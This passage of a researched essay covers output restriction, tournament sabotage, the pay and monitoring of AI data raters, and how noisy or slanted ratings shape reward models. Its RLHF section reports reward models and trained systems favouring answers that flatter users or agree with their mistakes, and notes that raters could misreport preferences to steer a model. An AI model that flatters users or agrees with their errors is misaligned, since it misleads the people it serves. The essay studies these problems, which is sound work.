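The farm pays $80 an hour in every row, but gets 50 kilos in the top row and 100 in the bottom row. If the harder work is as bad for a picker as losing $3, all ten are better off if everyone picks 5 kilos. But each of them would gain by speeding up alone, whether the others work slowly or fast. To keep the average low, the pickers have to be able to notice and discourage anyone who works faster.

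Workers who fear a ratchet effect also hold back together, but they do it to keep next month's rate from being cut, whereas here one person's extra work lowers everyone else's pay the same day. Raters who earn more for agreeing with one another have a similar reason to collude, and could do so by all picking the same easy answer.

### Fruit pickers in Britain

Bandiera, Barankay and Rasul (2005), in *Social Preferences and the Response to Incentives*, studied a British fruit farm that changed from this kind of relative pay to piece rates partway through a season. The average picker was at least 50% more productive under piece rates.

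Pickers held back more under relative pay when they worked alongside friends. Under piece rates, where one picker's speed did not reduce anyone else's pay, who worked nearby made no difference. Pickers may have cared about their friends' earnings, but the results fit equally well with friends being better at keeping an agreement to hold back.

The researchers separated these explanations by looking at a second type of fruit, which grew on tall, dense shrubs that hid the pickers from one another. If pickers held back purely out of kindness, they should have done it just as much there. They held back only when they could see each other, which rules out pure altruism and is consistent with the other explanation, that they held back because others were watching and they expected the same from them.

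The second fruit, which grows on tall shrubs, also helps address a weakness in the study. The farm changed its pay system on one date instead of randomizing it, so better weather or more experience could have raised productivity at the same time. Either should also have raised productivity on the tall shrubs, at least if the two crops responded similarly.

A manager would have trouble telling this collusion from a poor field from output records alone, because either would lower everyone's figures. An employer that suspects collusion can compare output from places or shifts where workers can see each other with output from ones where they can't, or with a standard the workers don't control. Piece rates removed the problem on this farm, but they put the risk of a poor field back on the pickers. They also give pickers a reason to restrict output if the farm uses today's harvest to set tomorrow's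 rate.

### Sabotage in tournaments

In a tournament, workers can move up the ranking by doing better or by making a rival do worse. Suppose two workers compete for a prize P, and each unit of lead over the rival raises the chance of winning by h. A worker can add e units to their own record through effort and take s units off the rival's through sabotage. Effort is as bad for the worker as losing e²/2 in pay, and sabotage as losing k·s²/2, where k is larger for people with more scruples or more fear of discovery. The worker does best at

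e = P·h and s = P·h/k.

With a prize of $100, h = 0.05 and k = 5, each worker adds 5 units through effort and takes 1 from the rival. Doubling the prize doubles both amounts. Because the workers sabotage each other by the same amount, neither is more likely to win than if both stopped.

In many offices, the easiest way to sabotage a rival is to give a poor account of their work rather than damage the work itself. *Tournaments and Office Politics* (Carpenter, Matthews and Schirm, 2007) reports an experiment with 160 students that allowed for this. In groups of eight, the students spent half an hour completing letters, addressing envelopes by hand and filling them. Everyone then counted each person's envelopes and rated the quality of one of them between 0 and 1. An experimenter acting as supervisor did the same.

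Under piece rates, students earned $1 per envelope, multiplied by a quality rating. The tournament paid the same way, plus $25 to the student with the highest total. Each scheme had an ordinary version, in which only the supervisor's count and rating affected pay, and a version in which pay depended on the average of eight assessments, one from the supervisor and one from each of the seven other students. In that version of the tournament, a student who reported no envelopes for a rival who had made 12 perfect ones lowered the rival's average by 1.5 and improved their own chance of winning the $25.

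To measure each student's actual output, the researchers hired a US Postal Service letter carrier, who had no stake in the result, to count the envelopes and judge whether the post could deliver them.

Students in the tournament made about 1.1 more envelopes each than under piece rates when only the supervisor assessed them, though the difference just misses significance at the usual 5% level. When students' assessments of their rivals counted towards pay, they made about 2.5 fewer than in the supervisor-only tournament, and so about 1.4 fewer than under piece rates. Quality also fell slightly.

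The lying was fairly restrained. A student had the best chance of winning by reporting zero for everyone else, but on average students credited their rivals with only about two quality-adjusted envelopes fewer than the letter carrier did. In the ordinary tournament, where their reports didn't affect anyone's pay, they still credited rivals with almost one fewer. That difference is only weakly significant, but it suggests that competition alone can make people less fair.

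Students seem to have produced less because they expected unfair reports. Only 60% of students in the tournament with peer grading expected their colleagues to report their output correctly, compared with 88% across the whole experiment. A low rating reduced the credit for every envelope, so making another one was worth less. In the simple model above, by contrast, sabotage takes a fixed amount off the record and leaves the reward for extra effort unchanged. However, the researchers asked about these expectations only after the work was over, so some students may have blamed unfair colleagues for their own low output.

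An employer can hire someone, like the letter carrier, to check a sample of peer reports. It can also stop using rivals' reports to set pay. Keeping the same rivals together is less promising. *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments* (Vandegrift and Yavas, 2010) compared fixed pairs of competitors with pairs that changed between rounds. People in fixed pairs chose sabotage less often, though not every measure of sabotage fell. They also performed significantly worse, because the less able ones did poorly.

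### Vegetable packers who chose their own pay

Workers who expect sabotage may also avoid jobs that encourage it. *Pay Inequity and Peer Dynamics* (Dugar and Kamei, 2025) tested this with professional vegetable packers in villages in West Bengal, India. The packers competed in small groups on how much they packed and how well. Each group's total prize money was the same in every tournament, but the gap between the winner's pay and everyone else's was small, medium or large. Each packer competed in two of these tournaments and then chose one for a final round. In some groups an impartial expert assessed the work, and in others the packers assessed each other.

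When the expert assessed the work, nearly all the packers chose the larger prize gap. When packers assessed each other, sabotage rose sharply with the size of the gap, mostly through unfair quality ratings, and offset the gain in output. Most of these packers chose the smaller gap. They avoided the most unequal tournaments even when Dugar and Kamei raised the total prize money along with the gap, so they gave up a chance of higher earnings to escape sabotage. A general dislike of competition or unequal pay is unlikely to explain their choice, since nearly all the packers assessed by the expert chose the larger gap.

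These results support Lazear's 1989 argument that a firm may earn more by keeping pay differences small when workers can harm each other. An outside assessor lets the firm offer larger prizes, but even in the groups that the expert assessed, packers with more at stake worked faster and packed less carefully, although quality counted towards the prize.

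## How people who rate AI output are paid, and how they respond

AI developers buy much of their rating work from intermediaries. The best known include Mercor, Scale AI (which runs the Outlier platform) and Surge AI (which runs DataAnnotation). These companies recruit the raters, set their pay and deadlines, and sell the finished data to a developer that raters usually know only as "the client". The developer wants judgements that improve its model. The intermediary also has to deliver them for the price it quoted, so it cares a lot about how long each task takes.

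The journalist Josh Dzieza interviewed more than 30 of these workers for an article in The Verge and *New York Magazine*, reposted on another website as *你可能會是下個目標* (2026) ("You could be the next target"). Besides writing and grading answers, some drew up grading criteria or wrote questions that a chatbot would fail to answer. Many were lawyers, designers, screenwriters or scientists. Mercor says about 30,000 professionals work on its platform each week. According to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026), Mercor pays them more than $4 million a day, or about $133 each.

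The work comes in bursts. Dzieza describes a developer that finds its model is weak at chemistry and pays an intermediary to find chemists. The chemists produce a batch of data, and the project pauses while the developer checks how the data affected the model. The developer may return with new instructions, ask for organic chemists only, or stop buying. In *I Work in Hollywood*, a screenwriter describes doing 20 contracts for five platforms in eight months. The intermediaries treat raters as independent contractors, so keeping thousands of people waiting for the next batch costs them nothing.

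### What raters earn

The lowest typical pay rate comes from *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a survey of 160 US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union and the advocacy group TechEquity. The highest rate comes from EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour*. Most of the rates in between come from Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income*, Business Insider, and Vermes' *The AI Industry Is Secretly Powered by Homeless People*.

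| Work | Hourly pay | What the figure is |
|---|---|---|
| Data work of several kinds in the US | $15 | Median that workers reported |
| Tagging videos for a Mercor project | $16, earlier $21 | Rate offered |
| Captioning and rating videos for Mercor | Up to $45 | Rate offered |
| Philosophy for Mercor | $55 | Rate offered |
| Poetry for Mercor | Up to $150 | Top rate |
| Dermatology for Mercor | Up to $250 | Top rate |
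| Civil rights law | Up to $400 | Top advertised rate |

The top rates don't show how many people earn them, or for how many hours. Breaking Even This Week, a newsletter, gives a second-hand report of an Outlier project that allowed three minutes of work every two days and paid $0.99 for it. That is $19.80 an hour, but only about 50 cents a day. Some people do earn a good living. One playwright told Dzieza they were making $10,000 a month.

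Unpaid waiting also lowers raters' effective hourly pay. In the union's survey, 66% of workers spent at least three hours a week at their computers waiting for tasks, and 26% spent more than eight. Only 30% said they were paid when no tasks were available. The median worker had 29 paid hours a week, which comes to $435 at $15 an hour. With eight additional unpaid hours of waiting, that worker would earn $11.76 for each hour at the computer.

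A union has an interest in drawing attention to poor conditions, and unhappy workers may have been more willing to respond. The survey also covered people who rate search results, so its median is a poor guide to what Mercor's lawyers earn. But it gives figures for a group of workers, whereas interviews can show that something happens but not how often.

### Timers, monitoring and removal

Many projects combine an hourly rate with a target time for each task. If w is the hourly rate, t the time the task takes and T the target, a rater who stops the clock at the target earns

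w × (t or T, whichever is smaller).

Once the target time for a task is shorter than the time a worker needs, shortening it further cuts pay just as a lower hourly rate would. A retail expert whom Dzieza interviewed had her target cut from eight hours to five and then to three and a half. If she earned $40 an hour up to the target and each task took her five hours, the last cut would have lowered her pay from $200 to $140 a task, or $28 for each hour she worked.

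| Target time | Pay for the task | Pay per hour actually worked |
|---|---|---|
| 8 hours | $200 | $40 |
| 5 hours | $200 | $40 |
| 3.5 hours | $140 | $28 |

Victoria (a pseudonym), a communications expert, told the Turkish news site Bianet that the client on her project sharply reduced the time allowed for each task, and that raters lost pay on assignments that ran over.

Mercor requires its raters to install time-tracking software. A television writer using the pseudonym Chris told Dzieza that the program, Insightful, tracked his work to the second and displayed a message asking whether he was working if he stopped typing for a few minutes. The company could deduct any time the program classed as unproductive. Data companies say they need such software to count hours accurately and to stop raters from using AI. A Mercor spokeswoman told the reporter of the Mint story that the company had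 caught some contractors using it.

Other workers later review much of the raters' work. Raters on Victoria's project worried that one poorly rated task could get them removed, but they rarely knew how much any score mattered.

Mercor calls removal from a project "offboarding". Chris sometimes saw people post that they had gone over the target time on a difficult task and hoped it would be all right, and the next day they were gone. Mercor states on its support page that the project team's decisions are final and that support staff cannot overturn them, though a contractor can ask the project lead for context. On DataAnnotation, workers often find out only when they log in and see no tasks, which they call "the dash of death". One man who had taught voice models to respond with the right level of feeling found that the support button had stopped working too. He never learned whether he had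 worked too much or the quality of his work had slipped. Raters who don't know why a colleague was removed have reason to guard against every possible cause, including being slow.

Mercor's spokesperson, Heidi Hagberg, told Dzieza that the work is project-based and can pause or end at any time, and that many of the complaints came from people who expected a full-time job. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits argue that the intermediaries control these workers so closely that the workers should count as employees. Bianet reports that in April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims that included misclassification and unpaid waiting time, though the settlement does not establish that the claims were true.

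### Whether the cuts follow fast work

Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed said that as projects went on, the demands grew, the time allowed shrank and the pay fell. This looks like the ratchet effect, but it qualifies only if the cuts came because workers had shown they could do more.

The best-documented pay cut was at Mercor in November 2025. Business Insider reported that Mercor ended a project for Meta called Musen, citing "project scope changes", and then offered the contractors similar work on a project called Nova. Musen had paid $21 an hour and Nova paid $16. According to Futurism's *Short Changed*, some 5,000 people worked on Musen at its peak, and Mercor explained the lower rate in its offer email by citing steadier work and higher limits on weekly hours. Someone who had worked 30 hours a week on Musen would need more than 39 hours on Nova to earn as much. Lindsay, a graphic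 designer who moved to Nova, told Dzieza it was exactly the same job. According to VnExpress' *World’s youngest self-made billionaires face backlash over alleged pay cuts*, Hagberg called the workers' claims "inaccurate".

Dzieza describes intermediaries cutting pay because the work has become slower. When a project resumes with new instructions, the tasks often take longer than before, so the price the intermediary quoted is now too low, and it cuts pay or pushes raters to hurry. These accounts contain no evidence that Mercor cut the rate because people had been tagging videos quickly.

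Other pay cuts also have explanations unrelated to speed. Katya, a Mercor rater, found that her third project was nearly identical to her first, except that it paid $8 an hour less and she also had to make the model fail, with no extra time. In Business Insider's *Pay cuts, poaching, and pivoting*, five current and former Outlier contractors complained of pay cuts and less work. OpenAI and Google, two major clients of Outlier's owner, Scale AI, had paused their work with the company after Meta invested in it. On Victoria's project, the workforce tripled at about the time the client shortened the tasks. Her own hours fell from twenty a week to a total of three over her last two weeks. When so many people are competing for tasks, an intermediary can cut pay without learning how hard they could work.

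Katya suspected that Mercor was using Nova to test how little it could pay without harming the data. If she was right, the company was learning the lowest pay workers would accept rather than how fast they could work. Workers would prefer to hide that minimum.

The evidence therefore fits tight budgets and a surplus of workers much better than it fits a ratchet. A ratchet is still possible, because the tracking software gives managers the record they would need to shorten a target after fast work, and they could do so without telling anyone. The intermediaries' own data could show which explanation is right. Targets should fall on projects where raters had been beating them if there is a ratchet, and after new instructions or a lower price from the client if budgets are the cause.

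### Rushing and working off the clock

When a manager announced new tasks on Katya's second project, everyone on the team's Slack channel stopped what they were doing and worked as fast as they could while a progress bar fell towards zero. Mimi, a screenwriter and single mother, told Dzieza that when she got a message at seven in the evening that new tasks were out, she rushed to work as many hours as she could before bed and ended up screaming at her child, who couldn't find something for school.

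An hourly rate alone gives raters no reason to hurry. If a batch contains 1,000 tasks and each takes two hours, raters on $40 an hour earn $80,000 between them. If they all finish each task in an hour and a half, they earn only $60,000. Raters hurry mainly because others may take all the tasks before they start, and because managers remove people who are slow.

In the union's survey, more than half of the workers who had an estimated time for each task felt that it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey didn't count their errors, but their view fits the result from the Fujian factories, where a bonus for speed led to more defects, though the raters face a threat instead of a bonus.

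Some raters meet the target by hiding part of their work. Chris turned off Insightful while he read the instructions, so that he would appear faster. If he still went over the target, he stopped tracking his time and finished the task without pay.

Chris hid how long the task took, unlike Roy's machine operators, who hid how fast they could work. If the retail expert needs five hours but records three and a half, the target looks realistic to her managers, so they have no reason to relax it and may even shorten it. Each rater who does this protects their own place but makes the next target harder for everyone, including themselves.

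Raters would do better if they all recorded their true hours, but it is hard for them to agree to do this because many can hardly talk to one another. Confidentiality agreements limit what they can share, and on Nova, Mercor deleted most of the Slack channels and switched off direct messages. In Cardella and Depew's experiment, workers who were judged as a group held back output only when they could talk first.

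Raters who work off the clock probably do little direct harm to their ratings, since they spend more time on each task. But they aren't paid for that time, and the company then plans its next project with figures that understate how long the work takes.

### Guessing what reviewers want and misstating expertise

A rater whose job depends on a reviewer's opinion has reason to look for the answer the reviewer would give, as in Prendergast's "yes men" model. Unclear instructions add to this. Chris complained to Dzieza that raters who asked for guidance were sent a picture of a corgi rolling its eyes, with the words "Use your judgment", even though they could be fired for judging badly. Neither the model nor Chris's account shows how often raters submit judgements they believe are wrong, so this response is supported more by theory than the others are.

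Raters can also claim hours they didn't work. Mercor gives this as a reason for its tracking software, but the only detailed accounts of misreported hours are from people who recorded fewer hours than they worked.

Claims about expertise are easier to test. Hartmann (2026), in *Who is the Pronoun Pro?*, hired two groups of crowdworkers, people who do small online jobs, through Prolific. They read Reddit comments and decided whether the word "they" referred to a group, to anyone in general or to one particular person. One group had told Prolific that they had skills in "English language" and the other had not. The self-described experts got 68.5% right and the others 69.0%, so the claim would not have helped an employer choose better workers. Some may have exaggerated their skills to qualify for better jobs, but Hartmann thinks it more likely that the category was too vague to pick out people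 who had studied linguistics.

### Handing the task to a language model

When her target fell to three and a half hours, the retail expert turned off Insightful and asked Microsoft's Copilot and ChatGPT how to write a question that they couldn't answer. She then asked another chatbot to check whether the result sounded like AI and, if it did, to make it sound more human. The client was paying for her knowledge from working in retail, but got a question based on chatbots' suggestions about what chatbots couldn't answer.

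Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. One hundred of them had collected written answers from crowdworkers, mostly through Prolific and Amazon Mechanical Turk, and 44 of those researchers had seen signs at least once that workers used language models. That figure doesn't measure what share of workers use them.

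The figure could be too high, because researchers who had seen the problem were probably more likely to answer a survey about it. It could also be too low, because many may not have noticed the problem in their own studies. Among those with more than five years of experience, 60% had seen it, perhaps because they are better at noticing it or because they have run more studies.

Two earlier estimates that Velutharambath and colleagues cite do concern workers. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues estimated that 30–40% of crowdworkers relied on language models to produce text. In 2025, Zhang and colleagues reported that 34% of Prolific participants admitted using them for open-ended questions. Models were weaker then, and people may be reluctant to admit to something that can cost them their pay. Both estimates are also for people writing short texts for researchers, so they are only a rough guide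 to what professionals on Mercor do now.

### Why detection is unreliable

The 44 researchers mostly relied on impressions. In 28 cases they suspected AI use because the writing style seemed like AI, and in 28 cases because a worker finished unusually fast. Fourteen noticed that several workers had given very similar answers. Only five used automatic detectors. Nine had the clearest evidence, because a worker told them about using AI.

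Velutharambath and colleagues explain that detectors become much less accurate when someone rewords the text, as the retail expert did, or when the text differs from the detector's training data. Detectors are even less accurate on text that a person and a model wrote together. Finishing quickly is better evidence of low effort than of AI use, since a worker can also rush without AI.

Even a fairly good detector would make many mistakes. Suppose a model wrote 300 of 1,000 answers, and a detector catches 60% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the answers people wrote. It flags 180 answers correctly and 35 wrongly, so about one accusation in six is false. It also misses the other 120 model-written answers. Of the 44 researchers, seven withheld payment from workers they suspected, 17 rejected submissions, and six kept the suspect answers in their data without treating them differently.

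Prevention is also difficult. Of the 44 researchers, 41 had expected workers to use language models, and 31 of those had taken precautions, most often a warning or an attention check. Some had disabled copying and pasting. All 44 still saw signs of AI use, though there might have been more without the precautions.

Chatbot use is even harder to detect when raters only choose the better of two answers. They leave no writing style to examine, and they can wait a few minutes before clicking to hide how quickly the chatbot answered. The survey did not cover this kind of judgement.

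### What discarded work costs

Bad work costs buyers money even if they catch it, because they have usually paid for it already. In Hartmann's study, 41 crowdworkers who described themselves as experts labelled 48 comments each. He paid them £15 an hour, a high rate for Prolific, regardless of accuracy. He later discarded the work of 23 of them, which raised the cost of 100 usable labels from $40.98 to $93.33.

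Not all 23 were careless. Hartmann began with these 41 crowdworkers and seven local students. He removed anyone who did worse than chance on a few comments that could be understood only by opening the original discussion, then kept the more accurate half of the rest. He kept 20 people, so about 40 must have passed the first step and about eight failed it. Even if all eight were crowdworkers, discarding only their work would have raised the price to about $51. The rest of the increase comes from keeping only the top half, which Hartmann did to imitate a researcher choosing the best assistants.

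The first step may also have caught some honest people. It used only four comments, and someone who normally gets 69% right would score below chance on them about one time in ten through bad luck.

The local students cost $68.75 per 100 labels, less than the crowdworkers' $93.33. But Hartmann did not apply the same discount to the students' work, and five of the seven also failed to make his final group. The crowdworkers were cheaper by his other measure, the cost per 100 correct labels before discarding anyone, at $59.82 against $85.13. A buyer who can use many imperfect labels might reasonably choose the crowdworkers, but one who needs each label to be right must also pay for checking or hire more carefully at the start.

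### Errors with other causes

Some mistakes come from the instructions, so different pay would not fix them. Hartmann told people to label "everyone" and "no one" as plural, but his definition of another category seemed to fit these words better, and many people followed the definition. Counting both answers as correct raised the average accuracy of his selected group by only about one percentage point, from 78.5%, so most of the errors had other causes. Poor preparation may matter more in commercial work, where 87% of the workers in the union's survey said they regularly got tasks they had not been adequately trained for.

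Fatigue is another likely cause. One worker told Dzieza about spending several 16-hour days inventing documents for an imaginary company, and others exchanged tips on Slack for staying awake. Nobody in these accounts measured whether tired raters made more mistakes. Pay contributes to the fatigue because people who don't know whether there will be work the next day have good reason to keep working while there is some.

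People also use language models out of habit or for help with their English. Nine of the 155 researchers admitted using AI to fill in parts of Velutharambath and colleagues' survey, which was voluntary and had no target time. Higher pay or longer deadlines might have kept the retail expert from using a chatbot, but they probably would not stop someone who now uses one for all their writing.

Raters have little reason to work off the clock unless they face a target time and a threat of removal. But rushing has mixed causes, since a bored rater may hurry even when nobody is timing the work. An employer can learn something about the cause by letting raters ask questions. Hartmann points out that confused annotators on an ordinary project might have asked him what he meant, and he could have corrected the instructions. When thousands of raters arrived on Nova, they found no team leaders to ask.

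## What careless and slanted ratings do to a trained model

How much a careless rating harms the trained model depends on what the rater does instead of reading the answers. Random clicks mostly make people's preferences harder to detect in the ratings, but a shortcut that many raters share, such as picking the longer answer, can make the ratings favor the answers people like less.

### When careless raters choose at random

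Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, model a rater who attends to a share η (eta) of the items and flips a coin on the rest. If an attentive rater would prefer answer A to answer B with probability p, the record shows a preference for A with probability

η·p + (1 − η)·½ = ½ + η·(p − ½).

With p = 0.8 and η = 0.6, this is 0.68. A reward model fitted to many such ratings still scores A higher, but by 0.75 instead of 1.39, and the developer needs nearly four times as many ratings to be equally sure that A is ahead.

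*Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (Liu, Cai and colleagues, 2025) also describes a milder kind of carelessness, which shrinks every difference in score by the same proportion. Shrinking the differences to 60% of their size turns p = 0.8 into 0.70, much like the coin flips. The two versions differ more when the choice is obvious. If attentive raters would choose A 99% of the time, coin flips lower this to 79% and the milder version only to 94%. The milder version seems closer to skimming, since someone who skims would still notice a terrible answer.

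Raters who flip coins never change which of two answers is chosen more often, but they can change which kind of answer scores higher on average. Suppose raters compare one flattering answer with ten honest ones. Attentive raters choose the flattering answer 60% of the time against nine of them, but only 1% of the time against the tenth, which is excellent. The flattering answer's score is then 0.09 below the honest average. If raters flip coins on 40% of items, those rates become 56% and 21%, and the flattering answer scores 0.08 above the honest average. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) prove that even light training on the scores makes flattery more common when flattering answers have the higher average.

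### When careless raters share a shortcut

Now suppose attentive raters would choose the longer of two answers only 30% of the time, and inattentive raters always choose it.

| What raters do | Longer answer wins | Its lead in the reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Read every item | 30% | −0.85 |
| Read 60% and flip a coin on the rest | 38% | −0.49 |
| Read 60% and pick the longer answer on the rest | 58% | +0.32 |

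In the last row, the reward model learns the wrong order. A million more ratings would only make the estimate of the 58% more precise. In this example, the order reverses once raters neglect more than about 29% of the items. The reward model may also learn to reward length itself.

Developers can deal with some rating habits more easily than others. *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (2026) followed three people who labelled the sentiment of texts. Over successive batches, their average run of identical labels grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 to between 1.7 and 1.9, while agreement fell. A rater who always clicks the left-hand answer without thinking does little more harm than one who flips a coin, as long as the developer places the answers at random. Random placement doesn't help against a habit of picking the longer answer.

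A developer who knows what errors raters make can correct for them, and *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) derives a training method that does so. In the coin-flip example, dividing the recorded lead over 50% by η recovers the true preference (0.5 + 0.18/0.6 = 0.8). But in the shortcut example, the same correction would increase the error, raising the preference for the longer answer from 58% to 63%. The developer therefore has to know both how often raters don't read and what they do instead.

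Small slants matter too, because later training can enlarge them. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, give an example in which a slant raises an answer's chance of winning from 50% to 53%. This adds about 0.12 to its lead over the other answer in the reward model's scores. Developers usually penalize the AI system for moving too far from its starting point. With a penalty of strength λ, training would in theory multiply the odds of the system giving the favored answer rather than the other by exp(0.12/λ), which is 3.3 if λ = 0.1.

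### How much noise there is

Estimates of the share of wrong labels in public preference data vary widely between datasets. *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (2026) gives 3.6% for HelpSteer, 39.0% for HH-RLHF and 47.8% for SHP. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports that HelpSteer's raters had to pass a training course and that reviewers checked their work manually, while HH-RLHF had fewer quality controls. SHP comes from online forums, not paid raters.

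*Two Minds Better Than One* (2025) cites studies suggesting that 20 to 40% of the pairs in open datasets may be corrupted. If random guessing caused an error rate of 20%, raters would have guessed on 40% of the items, since half of their guesses would be right by chance. But the estimates may count honest differences in taste as errors, because anyone making them has to decide which labels are wrong without knowing the right answer.

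Asking the same person twice avoids that problem. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and chose the same side 68% of the time. The sample is tiny, and people were least consistent where they had called one answer only slightly better, so much of the inconsistency may reflect close calls rather than carelessness.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, looked for people who had scored the same or similar items more than once. One person scored an identical exchange of greetings 10, 50 and 100 out of 100 on three occasions. They attribute most such inconsistencies to people having no real preference about the item. They argue that inattention cannot be the whole explanation, because people who passed attention checks were also inconsistent.

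In a dataset on how harmful prompts are, the less consistent half of raters also gave scores about 13 points lower than the rest. Dropping these raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. Part of this gap could come from the limits of the scale, since someone who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether dropping these raters would produce a better reward model.

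There is less evidence on what noise does to the finished AI system. Liu and colleagues reproduce results from a 2024 study by Gao and others, in which text-summarizing and conversational systems performed worse as the share of noisy preferences rose. But neural networks in general can often tolerate a good deal of random error with only a moderate loss of performance, according to research that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite. Tracing the harm to particular raters is harder still, because developers pool the work of many raters and often add AI-generated data.

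### Length, flattery and confidence

Raters tend to choose longer answers, but the difference is usually small. In Wang and colleagues' data from more than 6,400 raters, preferred answers were about 4% longer than the average answer on general questions and 9% longer on coding. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) also reports that preferred answers were modestly longer and slightly more positive in tone. In *Cheems* (2025), a study of Chinese preference data, raters favoured the longer answer when the gap in length was moderate, but the shorter one when the gap was very large.

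*Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites a finding by Eisenstein and others that a slight preference for longer answers in the ratings became much stronger after training. In one example, Wang and colleagues asked for a folk tune in a simple text notation. The original model wrote a tune and a short explanation. After training with a reward model based on the English-language ratings, it wrote a tune along with a guide to the notation, a list of software and five tips for composers.

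People may also prefer longer answers for good reasons. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) points out that a thorough explanation with evidence takes more words than a vague one. A preference for length is therefore a bias only if raters would choose differently after reading both answers properly.

The evidence of harm is clearer for flattery, because some flattering answers are false. A 2024 study by Sharma and others found that raters were more likely to choose answers that matched the user's beliefs, even after accounting for truthfulness and other qualities. Shapira and colleagues then tested public reward models on questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40% of the questions, the reward models gave the agreeing replies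 a higher average score.

They then had a model write several replies to each question and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more replies made agreement with the user's mistake more common on questions where agreement had scored higher, and less common on the others. This is good evidence that slanted scores change a system's answers, but weaker evidence that raters caused the slant, since it could also come from a reward model failing to identify the right answer.

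Some biases do seem to grow in the reward model itself. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025), reward models favoured jargon and vague statements far more than people did, but favoured agreeable answers about as much as people did. The evidence on confidence is weaker. *BiasReducer* (2026) tests reward models for a preference for assertive language, among other faults, but finding that preference in a reward model would not show that raters share it.

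### Whether pay causes these biases

The rushed work described in the previous section may contribute to these biases, since a rater who is short of time could easily use length as a sign of quality. But a rater with plenty of time might also like long or flattering answers, and in that case better pay would not help.

*Counting on Consensus* (2026), a review of research on labelling in general, concludes that flat payments per item reward speed over accuracy, and that long sessions without breaks tire labellers and make their answers more variable. These findings make it plausible that pay affects preference data, but they don't show that pay makes raters favour length or flattery.

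To find out, a researcher would need to assign raters at random to different pay rules, such as a fee per comparison or an hourly wage with or without a target time. All the groups would judge the same pairs of answers, including some in which the longer or more flattering answer was clearly worse. The researcher would then compare how often each group chose the worse answer in those pairs and train a separate reward model on each group's ratings. No such study appears to have been published.

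Existing data can't easily show whether working conditions slant preference ratings. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that preference datasets usually lack information on workload and breaks, and often don't identify the raters. They propose looking for changes in judgement over a long session or after a change in company policy, but have no direct evidence yet that working conditions have this effect.

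If working conditions matter, raters at the same company may make similar errors. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk give the example of 1,000 raters working in groups of 200, with a correlation of 0.1 between judgements within each group. Their ratings are only as informative as those of 48 independent people. Wang and colleagues found different habits at their two suppliers. Scale AI's raters tended to give strong preferences, while those at Translated, who handled languages other than English, more often called an answer only slightly better. The suppliers may have trained their raters differently, but the questions also differed, and the study did not compare pay.

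### Raters who try to steer the model

Some raters may care how the finished system behaves and misreport their views to influence it. Suppose five raters say, on a scale from 0 to 100, how cautious an AI system should be with medical advice. Their honest views are 40, 45, 50, 55 and 80, which average 54. If the fifth rater says 100 instead of 80, the average rises to 58, which is closer to what that rater wants. A developer who used the median would get 50 either way. Economists call a rule strategyproof if nobody can gain by misreporting.

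A majority vote between two answers is strategyproof if it decides nothing else, meaning that no rater can gain by voting against their own judgment. But a reward model also uses each comparison to predict others, so a rater who wants shorter answers in general could vote for a short answer even after judging the long one better.

*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that two existing methods for combining people's differing preferences are not strategyproof, meaning that raters can sometimes benefit by misreporting their preferences. In the worst case, a single dishonest rater can make the result of one of these methods almost worthless. Liu and colleagues summarize a defence that Hao and Duan proposed in 2024, in which the developer deals with the same raters repeatedly and tries to learn which of them is most accurate.

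This work shows what a determined rater could do, but not how often anyone does it. Most paid raters have little to gain from steering the system, since their pay doesn't depend on how it behaves and they often don't know which company is building it. A rater who did want to steer it would be hard to catch by checking for inattention, because that rater might read every answer carefully.

### When disagreement is not error

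The 68% in the first example could have come from raters who neglected 40% of the items and would otherwise have split 80 to 20, or from raters who read everything and split 68 to 32. With one rating per person, the totals look the same. In the second case the ratings contain no errors, and a developer who relabelled the 32% as mistakes would teach the reward model that everyone prefers A.

*Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) distinguishes five sources of problems in labelled data: error, ambiguity, impossibility, subjectivity and the labeller's identity. Each calls for a different response. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean comforting, clearer instructions could resolve the disagreement, but asking both to concentrate harder would not.

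Harvey and colleagues also warn that agreement does not prove a label is right, because people can misread the instructions in the same way. Raters who all pick the longer answer without reading either one would also agree perfectly.

Many developers nevertheless use agreement to clean their data. Wang and colleagues collected three to five ratings for each item and kept the three that agreed most. If those three still differed by more than two points, they dropped the item as too subjective or poorly judged. The remaining ratings agree very well (0.89, where 1 is perfect), which they credit partly to the filtering. The filter probably removed some careless work, but it also removed questions on which careful people disagree, so a reward model trained on the rest has less chance to learn that such disagreement exists.

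## Paying raters by checks against known answers

A company that wants to pay for careful ratings needs a way to measure care. One option is to mix gold questions, which are tasks with known answers, in with the ordinary tasks. Raters who get enough gold questions right earn a bonus, on the assumption that they read the other tasks just as carefully.

The company can also have an expert audit a rater by judging some of the same items and counting how often the two agree. Or it can run a self-consistency check by showing the rater the same item again later to see whether the answer changes.

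### What each check measures

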